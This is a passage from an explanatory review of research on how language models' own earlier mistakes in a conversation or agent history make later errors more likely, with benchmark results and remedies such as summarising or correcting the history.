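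Removing the draft from the context added about 3 points, and the search for contradictions added almost 8. The full method cut unsupported facts from about 7 to 3.5 per biography, while supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8. On a harder set of list questions, checks worded as open questions worked slightly better than checks worded as yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to answer yes-or-no questions as if the facts in them were true.

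The consistency check by Kalai and colleagues on SimpleQA showed that newer models also benefit from comparing separate answers. However, a fresh context removes the influence of the draft without adding knowledge. If the model has learned a false association, it may repeat the error in every context. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that Chain-of-Verification can therefore confirm wrong answers, especially in specialized fields such as engineering. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggested using a search engine to answer the checking questions, so that the evidence comes from outside the model.

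## Past mistakes in long conversations and multi-step tasks

A chatbot usually receives the whole conversation again each time it writes a reply, so a mistake in its first answer is still in the prefix when it writes its tenth. The same is true of agents, programs that use a language model for multi-step tasks, often with tools such as a web browser. Self-conditioning can therefore spread errors from one answer to the next, as well as within a single answer.

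### A running sum with planted mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that requires no knowledge of the world. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model adds its value to a running total. If "alone" is worth 46, "doubt" −64 and "adult" 84, the correct totals are 46, −18 and 66. The models had to state each total without writing out any reasoning.

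All the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, except the smallest in each family, got the first total right nearly every time. But by the 15th turn, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. The models could look up values alone or add two numbers alone almost perfectly, but they had trouble keeping a running total while also looking up values.

The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right value to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one wrong total did not automatically make later turns count as wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the runs went on, although the simple formula assumes that every step has the same chance of error.

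This fall in accuracy could come from the length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled the share that were wrong. If accuracy is lower at turn 100 than at the start even when all the earlier answers are correct, length is the likely cause. If accuracy at turn 100 falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, the mistakes cause that further fall, because the length stays the same.

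Both the length of the history and the wrong answers in it affected accuracy. Length affected larger models less, and models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, so increasing model size alone did not solve the problem. This is good causal evidence that past mistakes make new ones more likely in this task.

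### From wrong sums to false statements

The mistakes in the running sum are execution errors, since the prompt contained every number the models needed. Many hallucinations instead occur because the model lacks a fact. Applying the result to hallucination therefore assumes that past mistakes also reduce accuracy when the model has to recall the answer from its weights. It also assumes that a few false statements in ordinary prose have a similar effect to a long list of wrong answers in the same format. The second assumption is doubtful, since planting a wrong birth date in GPT-4o's biographies did not make the rest of each biography less accurate.

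In the running sum example, the model gets worse at the task itself, as if it were imitating an unreliable author. Errors can also spread when a model reasons sensibly from a false statement, as in the Varnholt biography.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) observed a model building on a false number in a counting task. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode switched off, processed a long list of records and numbered each one. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one number in the model's own history to make it 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting up by one from the false number, so its count was still 10 too high about 20 steps later.

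A long history can also cause errors even when it contains no mistakes. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model miscounted at least once in each of the 20 runs.

Studies of real conversations measure errors that are closer to hallucination, but the cause of those errors is harder to identify. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' medical questions and follow-ups. GPT-5 was wrong 38.6% of the time after a wrong answer and 6.3% of the time after a correct one. In four other models, errors were 1.9 to 4.2 times as common after a wrong answer as after a correct one. However, this pattern could also arise because some patients asked harder questions than others.

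Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had GPT-5.2 write 729 replies within 150 real ChatGPT conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked the new replies for harm caused by earlier ones and flagged 104 (14.3%). In 27 of these, GPT-5.2 repeated a false claim from an earlier reply or treated it as true. More often, it stuck to the content or style of an earlier reply although the user had asked for something else.

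The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. For the three most common problems, including repeated false facts, the judge no longer found any of the flagged cases, so length alone did not cause them. But a model can't carry over a false fact that is no longer in the conversation, so the test does not show that the new replies were more accurate overall.

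### Models that reason before answering

Sinha and colleagues repeated the running-sum experiment with Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, where the models write out their reasoning before answering. This time, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable regardless of how many answers in the history were wrong, even when all the answers were.

One possible reason for this is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct results, not for the most likely continuation of a text, so the model may learn not to copy a pattern of mistakes. Another is that the program deleted the reasoning from earlier turns. The model saw only its previous totals, not any faulty steps behind them, and could reason afresh on each turn.

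The models may also have recomputed the total by adding up all the values again, since their written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Reasoning makes this recalculation possible. In a separate test, GPT-5 could add 2,176 values in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy, while large models that answered directly, including DeepSeek-V3, failed with more than six.

This last explanation is hard to reconcile with the scoring rule. Read literally, the rule counts a correct total as a mistake if the previous total was wrong, so a model that recomputed the sum should have scored badly after a history of wrong answers. Either the scoring had an exception for such cases or the models used the previous total.

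Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not have the same effect. Gemma 3 models still became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in their history rose. However, the researchers had to leave the models' earlier reasoning in the history, because otherwise the models stopped reasoning after a few turns. The Gemma models therefore differed from the Qwen3 models in both training and history, and either difference could explain the result. Testing a thinking model with its old reasoning left in the history would help separate the two explanations.

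Later results suggest that reasoning helps in long conversations, but that models' earlier replies can still influence them. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of how well models follow long dialogues, reasoning raised the scores of all five model families that could switch it on or off, by 7.1 to 14.0 percentage points. It helped least when the model had to avoid acting too early. Huang and colleagues also found problems in reasoning models. For example, when a user asked Qwen3-4B to reflect on a piece of code, it wrote another version of the code instead.

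A sum also suits reasoning unusually well, because the model can always recompute it from the prompt, unlike a reference it never learned.

### False references in follow-up answers

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hallucinations in answers about the real world carry over to later answers. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model plays the user and asks follow-up questions until the tested model has given three answers.

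Outside programming, the tested model must cite a source for every factual claim. A judging program then looks up the sources, including the full text of papers where possible. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or the source does not fully support the claim. In programming, an answer counts as a hallucination if it contains an invented package or function.

Without web search, the average hallucination rate across the four subjects was 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. Web search lowered these rates to 30.2% and 38.2%. The rates are high partly because a true claim counts as a hallucination if the model cites the wrong source for it. On research questions, web search cut Claude's share of wrong references from 38.6% to 7.0%, but the cited source still failed to support 29.5% of its claims. The judge also makes mistakes, and it agreed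 with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim.

Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in the three subjects that required citations but fell in programming, where the researchers noticed that later questions tended to be narrower. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to self-conditioning, because the models often repeated false references. The table covers only research questions and shows how many of the false references in the first answers reappeared later.

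| Model | False references in first answers | Repeated later | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

Reasoning did not prevent repetition. With reasoning, the share was higher for GPT-5 and lower for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, but all these differences are based on small numbers of repeated references.

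The repetition shows that models often fail to detect or disclose a false reference, but it is weak evidence that one error causes new ones. The model playing the user had instructions to build on the earlier discussion. If an answer cites an invented paper on survival analysis and the user asks which method the paper used, the tested model can hardly answer without mentioning the paper again. A model might also have produced the same false reference without its first answer in the context.

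About 93% of the false references did not reappear, so repetition cannot explain most of the later errors. Those errors may occur because follow-up questions are about more obscure details. A better test would be to ask the same follow-up question after a correct first answer and after a false one.

*When Errors Become Memories* (2026) describes a design closer to this, for chatbots that store notes about a conversation. It plants an error, then checks whether the error stays in the notes and whether later answers state it or rely on it. An answer that mentions the error only to correct it does not count.

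### False premises about images

In conversations about an image, a model can check the facts against the image itself. *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents 4,992 such conversations, each with six questions. The third question assumes something false about the image, such as an object that is not there, and the next two build on that assumption. The last question asks the model to look closely at the image again.

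| Model | Correct at turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60% | 33% | 9% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 39% | 49% | 78% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65% | 37% | 65% | 76% |

The recovery at turn 6 suggests that the models could still use the image but had been going along with the conversation. However, the questions also differ in difficulty, since accuracy had already fallen at turn 2, before the false premise. Because the user introduces the error, the test measures how readily a model accepts a false premise more than how the model's own mistakes affect it. Kimi K2.5 was as accurate at turn 5 as at turn 1, so the collapse is not inevitable.

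Jiang and colleagues also tried several methods that change how a model picks its next token, including DoLa. None of them made much difference.

### Removing earlier answers

The simplest remedy is to remove the model's earlier answers from its context. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns, Gemma 3 12B continued the running sum correctly for longer. This worked because each new total depends only on the previous one, but many conversations depend on something said much earlier.

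Huang and colleagues tested several ways of shortening real conversations. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better answers than keeping the full text. Removing the replies but keeping the user's messages made answers slightly worse, and removing the whole history made them much worse. About 36% of later messages made sense without any history, which helps explain why a short history was often enough.

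Whether to keep a model's earlier replies in the conversation history depends on the task. In *Hy-MultiTurn*, keeping only the user's messages reduced errors in dialogues where models' own replies had led them away from the facts. In another kind of dialogue, the earlier replies helped models keep track of requirements that were easy to overlook.

A summary can also keep track of facts that change. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave three models 100-turn conversations in which they had to track things like budgets or warehouse stock. In one version, the model saw the full conversation, and in the other it saw only the latest message and a summary of the current state, which a separate program had calculated correctly.

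| Model | Accuracy with full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 21–100 | Correct summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 8% | 71% |

The summary made the prompt much shorter, removed the model's earlier answers and supplied the correct state all at once, so Şenol does not attribute the difference to past mistakes alone. In a separate test with short math problems, removing only the model's earlier replies raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 69% to 90%. These models are older and were not trained to reason at length, so the effects may differ in size in current models.

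The failures were also hard to notice. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, its repeated answers to the same question became more similar in wording, so comparing answers that all start from the same faulty history is a poor way to detect errors.

A model's own summary should help less than a verified one, because it can preserve the model's mistakes. If a chatbot has called Varnholt a chemist, its summary will probably repeat that and leave out text that might have cast doubt on it. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) proposes using summaries to keep a model behaving as it does with a short context, where it reasons more reliably. This addresses the problems caused by a long context, but a short one can still contain a false fact.

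### Correcting past errors

A developer can try to have a mistake corrected instead of removing it. Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total before each new step. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks soon filled their context and accuracy collapsed. Qwen3 models in thinking mode hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

Corrections from outside worked better. In Serval's counting task, a program repeated the last correct number before each new record. Although the false number was still in the history, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps, compared with none without the reminder.

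Agents' mistakes can also change things outside the conversation. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that fill in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. The researchers collected 319 cases in which an agent had saved a wrong entry. They edited the history but left the wrong entry in the saved plan, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over from there. The table shows what share the models got right of the next two or three entries that still needed filling in or correcting.

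| Change to the history | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| None | 50.1% |
| Added a note with no useful information | 50.6% |
| Added a note giving the mistake and the right entry | 65.8% |
| Rewrote the mistake as if the agent had saved the right entry | 43.7% |

Rewriting the mistake so that the history looked correct made the agent perform worse than leaving the history unchanged. One likely reason is that an agent has little cause to return to an entry that its history shows as correct. This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the drop in performance was on other entries.

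In a second experiment, agents that used everyday apps also did worse when their history falsely reported that an action had succeeded. They completed 28% of tasks in that case, and 45% when the history correctly reported that the action had failed. A chatbot has a similar problem if it drops a false statement from its history without telling the user, because the user has already read the statement and may have acted on it.

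The note's advantage came largely from the correct entry it contained. In a follow-up experiment, a note with only the correct entry raised the share of correct entries by 11.7 percentage points, compared with 16.5 for the full note. A note that identified the mistake without giving the correct entry had no clear effect. The agents were correcting mistakes that other models had made in the earlier steps, and they might respond differently to their own.
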